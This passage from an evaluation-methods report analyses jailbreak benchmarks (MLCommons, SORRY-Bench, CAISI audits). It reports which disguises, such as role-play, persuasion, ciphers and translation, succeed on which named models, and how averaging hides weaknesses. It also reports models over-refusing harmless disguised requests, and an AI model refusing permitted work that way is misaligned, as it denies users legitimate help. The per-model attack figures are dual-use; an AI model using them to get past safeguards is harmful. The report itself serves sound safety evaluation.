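The range is much narrower for hazards with a low baseline. For violent crimes, $g$ must be between 15.11% and 16.67%, so at least nine in ten of the unsafe answers to disguised requests came from models that had answered the plain request safely. For sexual content, $g$ could be between 0 and 17.67%. The negative gap there means that disguises prevented more unsafe answers than they caused, but some disguises may still have worked.

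These are the results for all 11 hazards, averaged over the eight models:

| Hazard | Resilience Gap (points) | Unsafe, plain (%) | Unsafe, disguised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56 | 16.67 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65 | 17.85 |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85 | 20.45 |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29 | 16.87 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21 | 14.78 |
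| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06 | 22.66 |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46 | 19.74 |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71 | 21.79 |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71 | 20.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06 | 16.05 |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31 | 17.67 |

The scoring rules may explain a little of this pattern. For privacy and sexual content, the judge scores only how much practical help an answer gives. For the other nine hazards, an answer can also count as unsafe because it presents the harmful behaviour as acceptable, which a character in a role-play might easily do without giving any usable help. But suicide and self-harm is scored on both criteria and also has a small gap, so the high baselines probably matter more.

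Readers need the underlying rates to interpret the gap. A model whose unsafe rate rises from 1% to 11% under disguise has the same gap as one whose rate rises from 30% to 40%, but few people would call them equally safe. MLCommons bases its grade on the unsafe rate under disguise and reports the gap separately to show how much of that rate the disguises added.

### Which disguises worked

Role-play and templates had the highest average unsafe rate, at 35.7%, followed by wrappers and schemas, which put the request into a structured format, at 32.8%. Encodings, direct overrides (which openly tell the model to follow different rules) and both categories of small wording changes were all between 12.0% and 14.9%. These four categories were about one to four points above the overall baseline, so the average gap of 7.57 points is too high for them and too low for the first two.

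Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks work better when they make a request look legitimate, or give the model a structure to fill in, than when they only change the surface of the text. This seems plausible, but the judge could also account for part of the difference. It is harder to tell whether a piece of fiction contains real help than whether a direct answer does, and a judge that wrongly flags fiction more often would inflate the role-play figure. The low rate for encodings is also ambiguous, because some models may not have been able to read them.

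### Models with the same average can have different weaknesses

An average over models hides which disguises work on which model. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this for 30 published attacks on ten models in *Jailbreak Foundry*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They used AI agents to turn each attack's paper, and its code where available, into a working program. The programs' success rates were higher or lower than the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points. They then ran all 30 programs on requests from AdvBench and used GPT-4o to judge every result.

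Three of the models show how much the results vary:

| Model | Average ASR over 30 attacks | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.13% | 0% | 82% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo is weak against every attack. GPT-5.1 fully resisted six of the attacks but failed against another almost every time. GPT-OSS-120B fully resisted 15, and two attacks account for nearly half of its failures. A test set without those two would have shown an average failure rate of about 5% and missed the model's most serious weaknesses.

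GPT-OSS 120B was also in the MLCommons benchmark, where its Resilience Gap was 3.3 points, so both studies found it robust on average. MLCommons hasn't published its results by attack category, so the model could have a similar weakness to one kind of disguise that the small overall gap doesn't show.

Different kinds of disguise also work best on different models. Attacks that put the request into a formal structure, such as code or a database query, succeeded 65.2% of the time on GPT-5.1 but only 2.1% of the time on GPT-OSS-120B. Fang and colleagues suggest that developers train commercial assistants to handle structured requests reliably, which may make them more vulnerable to this type of attack. They didn't test that explanation. Only three of the 30 attacks are in this group, according to their conference slides.

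Another comparison, between search strategies, depends heavily on one attack method. On GPT-4, attacks that revise the prompt using the model's answers succeeded more often than attacks that try several independent prompts (71.5% against 45.0%). On GPT-5.1, they succeeded less often (26.8% against 50.9%). But only five attacks use independent prompts, and two of them are versions of the same method, which succeeded 94% and 90% of the time on GPT-5.1. The other three average about 23.5%, so the reversal disappears without that method. These results are strong evidence that GPT-5.1 is very weak against that method, but weak evidence for the broader claim about search strategies.

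The attacks also differ in effort. Sixteen build their prompt in one pass, while others make repeated attempts or adapt to the model's refusals. Such a profile therefore mixes the effect of the disguise with that of the extra effort.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), found similar differences when they tested 13 attacks on ten models from 2023 to 2025. The average attack success rate was almost the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (23.2%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (23.6%). But one attack, which rewrites the request and hides it in another task, succeeded 79.5% of the time on Claude and 27% on Gemini. Another, which generates variations of ready-made templates, succeeded 1% of the time on Claude and 64% on Gemini. These figures would be much more useful than the average to anyone trying to protect either model.

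### Three reasons for a low score

The 2024 results from SORRY-Bench show why a low rate on disguised requests needs interpreting. Xie and colleagues ran their 20 transformations on eight models, all now old.

Persuasion raised the share of requests answered in 39 of the 40 combinations of model and persuasion style, and left it unchanged in the other. GPT-4o, for example, answered 30% of the plain requests and about 90% of those with a logical argument attached. Some of the increase could come from judging errors, since Xie and colleagues noticed that models sometimes respond to persuasion with a list that looks helpful but doesn't fulfill the request. Such errors are unlikely to explain all of an effect this large.

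Encoding the requests had the opposite effect on seven of the eight models, with all four ciphers lowering the share of requests answered. Mistral 7B answered 67% of the plain requests but at most 2% under any cipher. Xie and colleagues report that most models couldn't understand or carry out the encoded requests and often produced nonsense, which counted as refusal, so the lower rates aren't evidence of greater caution. GPT-4o was better at reading ciphers, and the share it answered rose by 12 and 16 points on two of them.

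The same disguise can raise one model's jailbreak success rate and lower another's. When requests were translated into Malayalam, Mistral 7B's rate fell from 67% to 9%, probably because its Malayalam is poor. Gemma 7B's rose from 18% to 73%, which suggests that it could process the language but that its safety training didn't carry over. GPT-4o's fell only slightly, from 30% to 26%. A test that used only the translated requests would make Mistral look like the safest of the three.

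A model can therefore give few harmful answers to disguised requests for at least three reasons:

- It recognises the harmful request behind the disguise and refuses it.
- It fails to understand the prompt or to carry out the task.
- It recognises the disguise and refuses because of that, whatever the request is.

A simple model makes the ambiguity explicit. Let $u$ be the share of variants that the model can understand and carry out, $d$ the share of those that it refuses because of the disguise, and $h$ the share of the remainder that it refuses because of the harm. If it answers everything else harmfully, and the judge makes no errors, then

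$$\text{ASR} = u\,(1-d)\,(1-h).$$

An ASR of 5% could mean that the model understands only 5% of the variants and refuses none of those. It could also mean that the model understands every variant and refuses 95% of them, because of either the disguise or the harm.

A model that is safe because it can't read a cipher may become unsafe when its developer makes it more capable. A model that refuses because it detects a disguise may comply when the disguise is new, and it may also refuse harmless requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that refusing prompts with the marks of known jailbreaks may have little effect on a model's usefulness to society. This may be true of refusing elaborate jailbreak templates, but it is much less likely to be true of refusing role-play or requests translated into Tamil.

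### Harmless requests in the same disguise

The most informative control is to put harmless requests through the same transformation. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, did this with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. They replaced letters with look-alike characters and placed the result in a template that labeled the text as encoded. They also tested the template with unencoded text, which separates a reaction to the template from a reaction to the look-alike characters.

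The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, followed by the percentage of harmless requests refused:

| Model | Plain | Template only | Template and encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93 / 10 | 99 / 83 | 98 / 99 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93 / 11 | 92 / 12 | 88 / 33 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 96 / 16 | 98 / 46 | 93 / 50 |
| Mistral 7B | 37 / 1 | 60 / 12 | 91 / 64 |

Under the encoding, Llama refused practically everything, while Qwen still answered two-thirds of the harmless requests. In a test with only harmful requests, Llama would look slightly safer, because it refused 98% of them and Qwen refused 88%. Most of the change in Llama's refusals came from the template. Llama refused 83% of harmless requests inside the template even when every word was readable. The template made almost no difference to Qwen.

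Mistral's refusals of harmful requests rose from 37% to 91% with the disguise, but a large part of the rise was indiscriminate, because Mistral also refused more harmless requests. In a benchmark that compared only harmful requests, the disguise would appear to have made Mistral much safer.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models could decode the text, because a model may refuse a request it can't read. All four decoded the look-alike characters at least 88% of the time. Mistral refused every request in a second encoding, whether harmful or harmless, but it couldn't decode any of them, so those refusals don't show how it responds to harmful requests. In another check, they removed answers that only repeated the prompt, because the judge had been counting these as refusals.

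The control can also reveal progress that the usual measure misses. Tülu 3 is available in versions from three stages of its training. Under the encoding, refusals of harmful requests went from 99% at the first stage to 94% at the last, a change small enough to be due to chance. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%. The model had become much better at telling the two apart, but judged on harmful requests alone, it would seem unchanged or slightly worse.

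These results come from four small models, and the main comparison uses a single encoding. Llama refused nearly all requests in that encoding, harmful and harmless alike, but in a second encoding it refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones. So the control's result applies only to one model and one encoding, and testers would have to repeat the control for every transformation whose low score they want to interpret.

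A separate safety detector can make the same mistake as a model. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a detector trained on plain harmful requests fired on 78% of harmless prompts placed in a jailbreak template. That rate fell to 0% after training that included harmless prompts in the template. Both versions caught every harmful prompt in the template, so they would have scored equally on an attack test.

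For role-play, the harmless request has to fit the same scene as the harmful one. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) puts both requests in the same position in the same text, with the same topic and requested form of answer. Two of its pairs were flawed because one supposedly harmless request was still harmful and another was garbled. Removing them changed the affected results by less than one percentage point, but nobody had independently checked the remaining pairs.

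### Questions with known answers

Harmless requests also test understanding, but a fluent answer may still be wrong. Testers can measure the loss of ability more precisely by disguising questions that have a correct answer. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) made models treat mathematics and biology questions as forbidden, for example by rewording a sum so that it was about counting bombs, and then checked whether a jailbroken model still answered correctly.

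Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the Anthropic models they tested, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 with its longest thinking setting lost 7.7%. Most of the 28 jailbreaks were ciphers, and Haiku failed to decode some that a stronger model could read. With jailbreaks that didn't use ciphers, every model stronger than Haiku lost less than 10%.

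These losses would be larger in ordinary use, because Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking for each combination of jailbreak and question set and kept the best. The loss was also larger on questions that needed more reasoning. Still, the trend suggests that as models improve, failure to understand explains less of a low attack success rate. If a model loses 8% of its accuracy when requests are disguised but gives 80% fewer harmful answers, most of the drop in harmful answers must have another cause.

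### The models that did better under disguise

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, three of the larger models in MLCommons v1.0, had negative Resilience Gaps. Maple and colleagues list several possible explanations, including genuine robustness, and say their data can't distinguish between them.

Recognising the harm behind a disguise doesn't easily explain a negative gap. A model that recognised the harm in every variant would treat each one like the plain request, so its gap would be about zero. A negative gap could arise because the disguise prevented answers the model would otherwise have given, because it kept the judge from detecting them, or by chance, since each model's baseline rests on 264 plain requests.

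The controls would give different results under each explanation:

| Explanation | Harmless requests in the same disguise | Questions with known answers in the same disguise |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't understand the prompt | Nonsense or irrelevant answers | Many wrong answers |
| The model reacts to the disguise | Many refusals | Many refusals, but mostly correct when it answers |
| The judge misses harmful answers | Normal answers | Mostly correct answers |

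In the last case, people reading a sample of the answers that the judge marked as safe would find harmful ones. This is most likely for encoded answers, and more likely for a capable model, which can reply in a cipher that the judge fails to decode.

Refusing a borderline request because it is disguised may be sensible, since the jailbreak template gives the model a reason to suspect bad intent. If these three models are responding to that suspicion, the template should make them more cautious with borderline requests, but they should still answer clearly harmless ones. Refusing the clearly harmless ones too would suggest that they refuse indiscriminately, as Llama did.

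Failure to understand seems the least likely explanation for disguises in ordinary language, though it remains possible for encodings. These are large, recent models, and Zhu and colleagues found little loss on ordinary-language disguises in all but the weakest Claude model. MLCommons recorded each model's unsafe rate by attack category, which would help here, but it hasn't published those figures. If a model's rate fell below its baseline only with encodings, failures of reading or judging would be the most likely explanations. If the rate also fell with role-play, a reaction to the disguise would be more likely.

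Maple and colleagues say they may test separately for refusals triggered by the disguise in future. A full test of these three models would require 264 harmless counterparts, each in 11 disguises, or 8,712 additional answers. A sample of 50 counterparts would require only 1,650 and should be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between Llama and Qwen.

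## How the mix of variants sets the reported rate

Suppose a model complies with 60% of role-play variants and 5% of cipher variants. The same model will have an attack success rate (ASR) of 49% on a test set of 80 role-play variants and 20 cipher variants, but 16% on a set of 20 role-play variants and 80 cipher variants.

In general, let $w_g$ be the share of the test set that belongs to kind of transformation $g$, and $a_g$ the success rate on that kind. Then

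$$\text{ASR} = \sum_g w_g\,a_g, \qquad \sum_g w_g = 1.$$

The success rates $a_g$ depend on the model, the seed requests and the judge, but the testers alone choose the weights $w_g$. Moving a share $\delta$ of the set from kind $g$ to kind $h$ changes the ASR by $\delta(a_h - a_g)$, so switching a tenth of the set from ciphers to role-play adds 5.5 points in this example. The mix matters more when the success rates differ more between kinds, so it matters a great deal for a model like GPT-OSS-120B, which resisted most of the attacks Fang and colleagues tried but was very weak against a few.

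Testers often set their weights by accident. Xie and colleagues took SORRY-Bench's 20 transformations from earlier research, and a plain average over them weights writing styles at 30%, persuasion at 25%, ciphers at 20% and translations at 25%.

### One audit, several rankings

The November 2026 audit in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* ran all 20 transformations on 17 systems. These are the results for three commercial models and one small open model, as percentages of requests that the judge considered fulfilled:

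| Model | Plain | Writing | Persuasion | Cipher | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0 | 19.3 | 17.0 | 4.7 | 9.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2 | 19.9 | 45.1 | 0.8 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2 | 23.6 | 47.9 | 0.8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.1 | 24.1 | 82.8 | 1.4 | 18.3 |

For Claude Opus 4.8, the average over all 20 transformations is

$$0.30 \times 23.6 + 0.25 \times 47.9 + 0.20 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 7.1 = 21.0.$$

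The same calculation gives 13.4% for GPT-5.5. Other selections from the same 20 transformations give very different comparisons:

| Transformations included | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 21.0% | 13.4% |
| Persuasion only | 47.9% | 17.0% |
| All except persuasion | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| Ciphers and translations only | 4.3% | 7.5% |

Opus looks almost three times as vulnerable as GPT-5.5 when the test set contains only persuasion variants, but GPT-5.5 looks more vulnerable when it contains only ciphers and translations. The two models tie when persuasion is left out, so the five persuasion transformations, out of 20, account for the entire 7.6-point difference in the full average. A tester who left those five out could still describe the set as 15 published transformations from a well-known benchmark.

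The mix also determines the sign of the Resilience Gap. For Opus, the gap is about −2 points with all 20 transformations, +25 with persuasion alone, and −19 with ciphers and translations. A reader who saw only the full average might conclude that disguising a request makes Opus slightly safer, even though persuasion doubles the share of requests it answers.

Qwen2.5-1.5B had the lowest rate on plain requests of any model compared, at 13.1%. Its rate was highest, at 91.5%, for misrepresentation, in which the user gives a false account of themselves or the situation. The average over all 20 transformations was 32.8%, which shows that disguises work on this model but not that one of them works nearly every time.

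An average can also hide a weakness in a model that was already unsafe. VibeThinker-1.5B, a small reasoning model, answered 83.0% of plain requests and an average of 58.4% of disguised ones, so its gap is about −25 points. But changing the writing style raised its rate to 87.7%, and persuasion raised it to 97.1%. Ciphers (6.9%) and translations (25.9%) lowered the average, probably because a model this small often can't follow them.

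### How far to trust these figures

The audit used SORRY-Bench's own judge for the transformations, and that judge records a success much more often than the audit's other judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. On plain requests, it gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.0%, while Haiku gave 3.4%. Part of the difference is probably that the judges define success differently. SORRY-Bench's judge checks whether the model fulfilled the request, and the set includes requests, such as help with a lease, that a safety judge may not classify as harmful.

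The ranking of the models also depends on the judge. With Haiku as the judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B does not have the lowest baseline, because its rate on plain requests is 5.7%, slightly above the rates of all three commercial models. The rise to 91.5% under misrepresentation is far too large to disappear with a different judge, though the exact figure would probably change.

GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 54 of the 440 plain requests, and OpenAI's filters blocked another 37. The audit counted all 91 as safe, which mixes the model's behaviour with that of the service around it. If the same share of its answers to persuasion were empty or blocked, excluding them would raise its rate on persuasion from 17.0% to about 21%. That is still less than half the rate for Opus, so the difference looks real.

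The evidence that GPT-5.5 is weaker against ciphers and translations is less convincing. When a model responds to a cipher prompt with a harmful answer in plain English, the audit's decoding step can hide the harm. If Opus gave such answers more often than GPT-5.5 did, that alone could explain Opus's lower rate on ciphers.

The Resilience Gaps are approximate too, because the audit may not have used the same generation and judging settings for the plain requests as for the variants. Results also vary somewhat between runs with identical settings. When the researchers ran one version of the open model OLMo 3 twice on the plain requests, Haiku's rate changed from 3.0% to 3.9%, and only 63% of the answers were identical. A gap of −2 points for Opus is therefore hard to distinguish from zero.

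### Comparing one release with the next

A change in the mix of variants can look like progress over time. MLCommons' average Resilience Gap fell from 19.8 points to 7.57, and Maple and colleagues warn against reading that fall as progress. The published results allow a rough estimate of how much the mix alone could matter.

If 80% of the variants in version 1.0 had been role-play and templates (35.7% unsafe) and the rest had come from the four least successful categories (12.0% to 14.9%), the same eight models would have had an unsafe rate of about 31%. That is about 20 points above the baseline of 11.08%, a gap as large as in version 0.5.

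Excluding an attack sets its weight to zero. Maple and colleagues left one attack out of their results. Had they included it and weighted all attacks equally, the average unsafe rate would have been between 17.1%, if the attack never worked, and 25.4%, if it always did, and the gap would have been between 6 and 14 points. The exclusion was reasonable, since a rate from a judge that can't read the answers would be meaningless, but the headline figure depends on that exclusion.

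The average also depends on the mix of models, because the small ones had much larger gaps than the large ones. Maple and colleagues aimed for five of each size but ended up with three small and five large after two models became unavailable from a hosting company. If both were small and would have behaved like the other three, the overall gap would have been about 10 points instead of 7.57.

Testers can separate the effect of the mix from a change in the models if they know the success rate for each kind of transformation in both releases. With a prime marking the new release,

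$$\text{ASR}' - \text{ASR} = \sum_g (w'_g - w_g)\,a_g + \sum_g w'_g\,(a'_g - a_g).$$

The first sum is the effect of changing the weights, and the second is the effect of changes in the success rates. Public-health statisticians do something similar when they compare two countries' death rates after adjusting for age. But the second sum reflects a change in the models only if the seed requests, the judge and the attacks within each kind stayed the same, which they did not between versions 0.5 and 1.0.

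Dividing by a reference model's rate, as MLCommons does for its grades, doesn't remove the effect of the mix either. On the MLCommons scale, a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 is "Good" and one from 1.5 up to 3 is "Fair". If GPT-5.5 were the reference model in the SORRY-Bench audit, Opus would have a ratio of 1.56 ("Fair") with all 20 transformations and 0.98 ("Good") without persuasion.

### How official and company tests choose their disguises

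The simplest mix uses only one jailbreaking technique. In September 2025, CAISI, a US testing centre within the standards agency NIST, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US models tested.

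The 94% rate is strong evidence that the DeepSeek model was easy to break, because an attacker needs only one disguise that works. The 8% rate is weaker evidence that the US models were hard to break, because another technique might have done better against them. Differences in success rate between models can be specific to one technique, as they were for Claude and Gemini in the comparison by Xu and colleagues.

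In July 2026, CAISI used a broader method to test GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The testers wrote 30 requests for help with offensive hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. They tried 30 public jailbreaks and scored each model on the one that worked best against it. In the formula, this puts all the weight on one jailbreak, which can differ from model to model.

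This method avoids the problem with SORRY-Bench's average, since adding weak jailbreaks to the list can't dilute the result. It also reflects how a realistic attacker would try well-known jailbreaks and keep the best. The score still depends on the list, because a model will look safer than it is if the list omits its main weakness.

GLM-5.2 complied with few of the 30 requests, even under the jailbreak that worked best on it. CAISI also measured how much of the relevant detail each answer contained, and the jailbreak tended to reduce that amount. A jailbreak that gets more answers may therefore be less useful to an attacker than its success rate suggests.

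The mix of requests mattered even more than the disguises. GLM-5.2 refused most of the overtly malicious requests, but it never refused the ten tasks that involved building working exploits for software flaws and had no overtly malicious framing. A single refusal rate for "cyber misuse" would depend almost entirely on how many of each kind the testers included, so CAISI was right to report them separately.

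The models' safeguards also differed. CAISI tested the US models with the safeguards the public gets, including separate classifiers where the developer uses them, and the open-weight models with none added. This is a sensible comparison for someone choosing between the products as available, but it can't establish which model has better refusal training. People who run an open-weight model themselves can also remove its refusals altogether, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse such a model.

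OpenAI's fixed test of GPT-6 Astra uses prompts that attacker models wrote to break older GPT models, so each kind of disguise appears roughly as often as those attackers used it. The resulting rate is good evidence of whether similar attacks still work on Astra. It would be a poor basis for comparing Astra with another company's model, because the attackers never looked for that model's weaknesses.

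### Choosing the weights

An equally weighted average depends on how the testers divide up the disguises. If Xie and colleagues had counted persuasion as one transformation, with the average rate of its five styles, there would be 16 transformations instead of 20. The audit's averages would then be 14.3% for Opus and 12.5% for GPT-5.5, and the difference would shrink from 7.6 points to 1.7. Giving each of the four families the same weight brings the difference back to about 7 points. MLCommons' taxonomy, which excludes attacks that switch languages, would give translation no weight.

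The main advantage of equal weights is that testers can fix them before seeing any results, so they can't choose the mix that favours a particular model. This makes equal weights a reasonable convention for tracking models on one unchanged test, but it doesn't make the average an estimate of anything outside the test.

Another option is to weight each disguise by how often people use it. A company with records of attempted jailbreaks could estimate how often attempts against its own product succeed, which is probably the figure that matters most for everyday misuse. But the records contain only the attempts the company noticed. Suppose half of the real attempts on Opus use persuasion and half use ciphers, but monitoring catches 20% of the persuasion attempts and 80% of the ciphers. Ciphers will make up 80% of the records. With the audit's success rates, the weighted average would be about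 10%, but the true figure would be 24%. The error would be worst for disguises that are hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

Attackers also adapt to the model they are using. If persuasion works well on Opus and slang works best on GPT-5.5, people who want to misuse the two models will end up using different disguises. Each company would then be right to weight the variants differently for its own product, but comparing the two averages would mix differences between the models with differences between their users.

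Counts from published sources are easier to get than misuse records. MLCommons' taxonomy shows how common each mechanism was in the research papers and practitioner sources used to build it. Using those figures as weights would mostly favor the mechanisms researchers like to write about. A cipher that makes an interesting paper may be rare in practice, while a simple lie about one's job may be common but hardly ever appear in papers.

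A stated threat model can determine some of the weights. If the attacker copies one prompt from a public forum and gives up if it fails, the weights should reflect what is on the forum. If the attacker can test every disguise in advance, the most effective disguise for each model should get all the weight. In the audit, this gives a rate of 58.5% for Opus, using a logical argument, and 26.1% for GPT-5.5, using slang. According to the audit, these maximum rates don't describe ordinary use.

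Few threat models are precise enough to say that persuasion deserves 25% and not 15%. Testers can deal with this by checking whether their conclusion holds over a range of weights. Take a mix of persuasion with ciphers and translations, and let $p$ be the share of persuasion. Using the rates above, Opus has a higher ASR than GPT-5.5 whenever

$$47.9p + 4.3(1-p) > 17.0p + 7.5(1-p),$$

which is true if $p$ is above roughly 9%. Someone who thinks attackers use persuasion at least a fifth of the time doesn't need to settle on an exact figure to conclude that Opus is the more vulnerable of the two.

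Some comparisons don't depend on how the families are weighted. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a higher rate than Opus in each of the four families, so its average is higher under any weighting of them, although its rate on plain requests was lower. The margins for writing styles and ciphers are under one point and could be due to chance, so the order would be in doubt if the mix were almost entirely those two families. With any substantial share of persuasion or translation, only a different judge or different seed requests could reverse the order.

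Testers can also publish the rate for each kind of disguise and leave out the average. This is the most informative choice for developers, who need to know what to fix, and it lets readers apply their own weights. It is less convenient for a company that needs one threshold for approving a model. That company can still calculate an average, but it should choose weights that match its own users and state them next to the result.

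The SORRY-Bench audit publishes enough data for readers to do this for several models. MLCommons pools its results, so a company that expects mostly role-play attacks can't tell which of the eight models would suit it best.

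## Combining results across variants and attempts

Suppose testers make three variants of each of four seed requests and collect one answer to each variant. Three of the twelve answers are successes for the attack:

| Seed request | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The testers could report an attack success rate (ASR) of 25%, 50% or 75% from this table. Three of the twelve cells are successes, so the mean is 25%. The best single variant, A, works on two of the four requests, or 50%. Three of the four requests succeed with at least one variant, so union coverage is 75%.

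Let $x_{ik}$ be the entry for request $i$ and variant $k$, with $n$ requests and $K$ variants. The three measures are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i}\sum_{k} x_{ik}, \qquad \text{best single} = \max_{k}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} x_{ik}, \qquad \text{union} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max_{k}\, x_{ik}.$$

The equally weighted mean is the chance of success for someone who picks a variant at random and tries it once. The best single rate is the success rate of an attacker who already knows which variant works best and uses it once on every request. If testers pick that variant from the same results they use to calculate its rate, luck inflates the rate slightly. Union coverage is the share of requests that an attacker could get answered by trying all $K$ variants.

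Adding a variant to the table can't lower the best single rate or the union, because both are maximums, and adding an item to a list never lowers its maximum. The mean can rise or fall. If a fourth variant fails on every request, the mean drops to 19% and the other two measures stay the same. If it succeeds only on request 4, the mean and the best single rate stay the same, and the union rises to 100%.

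Papers use the names of these measures inconsistently. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers use "Top-1" both for success on at least one of many attempts and for the success rate of the best single template. In the table above, the first meaning gives 75% and the second gives 50%.

### Two attacks, three rates each

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026), a study separate from the MLCommons benchmark, measured all three rates for two families of attack. It used 100 requests from HarmBench and small open models.

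In the first family, an attacker model rewrites the request, reads the target's answer and tries again. Maple and colleagues combined three sets of instructions for the attacker model with limits of one, two or three rounds, which gives nine configurations. The second family uses examples to teach the target a letter code and then sends the request in that code. Its 36 configurations differ in how many letters the code changes and how many examples the target gets.

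| Attack and target | Mean | Best single | Union | VSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, Mistral 7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% | 0.425 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3 0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | 0.312 |
| Letter code, Mistral 7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% | 0.803 |
| Letter code, Qwen3 0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% | 0.864 |
| Letter code, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% | 0.842 |

The last column is the Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM), which Maple and colleagues propose as a warning that a headline rate is untypical:

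$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best} - \text{mean}}{\text{best}}.$$

This measure is 0 if every configuration does equally well. A value of 0.803 means the best configuration succeeds about five times as often as the average one. Someone who saw only the letter code's 81% success rate on Mistral would badly overestimate how often most of its configurations succeed.

The VSM depends heavily on which configurations the testers include. The mean across $K$ configurations is at least the best rate divided by $K$, so the VSM can't exceed $1 - 1/K$, which is 0.67 for three configurations and 0.97 for 36. Adding configurations that never work pushes the VSM towards that limit.

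For the rewriting attack on Mistral, six of the nine configurations stop after one or two rounds. If we count only the three longest, the mean rises from 39.7% to 59% and the VSM falls from 0.425 to 0.145. The union is 88% either way, so the shorter runs lowered the mean without adding any requests to the union. They may be earlier stages of the longer runs.

The letter-code results have a different problem. In six of the 36 configurations, the code changes no letters, so the model receives the request in readable English. On Mistral, these six produced 394 of the 574 successes and covered 95 of the 100 requests. The 30 configurations that encode the request added the remaining five. Maple and colleagues give no baseline rate for the plain requests, so it is unclear how much of the 100% combined success rate is due to the attack.

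### Do different variants reach different requests?

The union exceeded the best single rate by 18 to 33 percentage points in all five comparisons. Maple and colleagues conclude that the variants are complementary, meaning they succeed on different requests. But chance would also produce a gap, because the attacker model can write new prompts each time. Even two runs with the same instructions would probably succeed on somewhat different requests.

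The published rates allow a rough check. With three rounds on Mistral, the three sets of instructions succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests. If these results were independent, all three would fail on $0.47 \times 0.45 \times 0.31$, or 6.6%, of requests. The union would then be about 93%, but the observed figure is 88%. The same calculation for every model and number of rounds gives:

| Target and rounds | Three separate rates | Union if independent | Observed union |
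|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 1 | 19%, 17%, 24% | 49% | 48% |
| Mistral, 2 | 42%, 31%, 47% | 79% | 75% |
| Mistral, 3 | 53%, 55%, 69% | 93% | 88% |
| Qwen3, 1 | 28%, 31%, 35% | 68% | 66% |
| Qwen3, 2 | 53%, 56%, 61% | 92% | 88% |
| Qwen3, 3 | 61%, 64%, 75% | 96% | 93% |

The observed union is lower in all six cases, though sometimes only slightly. The instructions therefore tended to succeed on the same requests, probably because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Each set of instructions may still suit some requests particularly well, but the size of the union isn't evidence of that.

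A better comparison would be three runs of the best set of instructions. If every request had the same 69% chance of success on each run, 97% of them would succeed at least once in three runs. If 69 requests always succeeded and 31 never did, the figure would stay at 69%. The observed 88% lies between the two, so it could be more or less than repetition alone would achieve.

Testers can separate the effect of varied instructions from the effect of extra attempts by running the best variant as many times as there are variants in the union. If three variants together covered 88% of requests and three runs of the best one covered 75%, using different instructions would have added about 13 points. If the three runs also covered 88%, using different instructions would have added nothing beyond the extra attempts.

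Maple and colleagues ran each configuration once per request, to separate the effect of the instructions from that of repeated sampling. This works for comparing configurations, but a union over three configurations still gives the attacker three attempts. A defender should take the 88% seriously whether it comes from the different instructions or the extra attempts, because an attacker can reach those requests either way. The cause matters for deciding what to fix, since blocking one set of instructions would help much less if repeating another works just as well.

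### How success grows with the number of attempts

If one attempt on a request succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, then $K$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

With $p$ at 1%, this is 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 392, although no single attempt has become more effective.

The formula applies to one request at a time. Applying it to the average success rate over many requests overestimates coverage whenever the requests differ in difficulty. Suppose a model never answers one request and answers another 20% of the time. The average is 10%, so the formula gives 88% coverage after 20 attempts. The correct figure is about 49%, because the first request never succeeds and the second almost certainly succeeds at least once.

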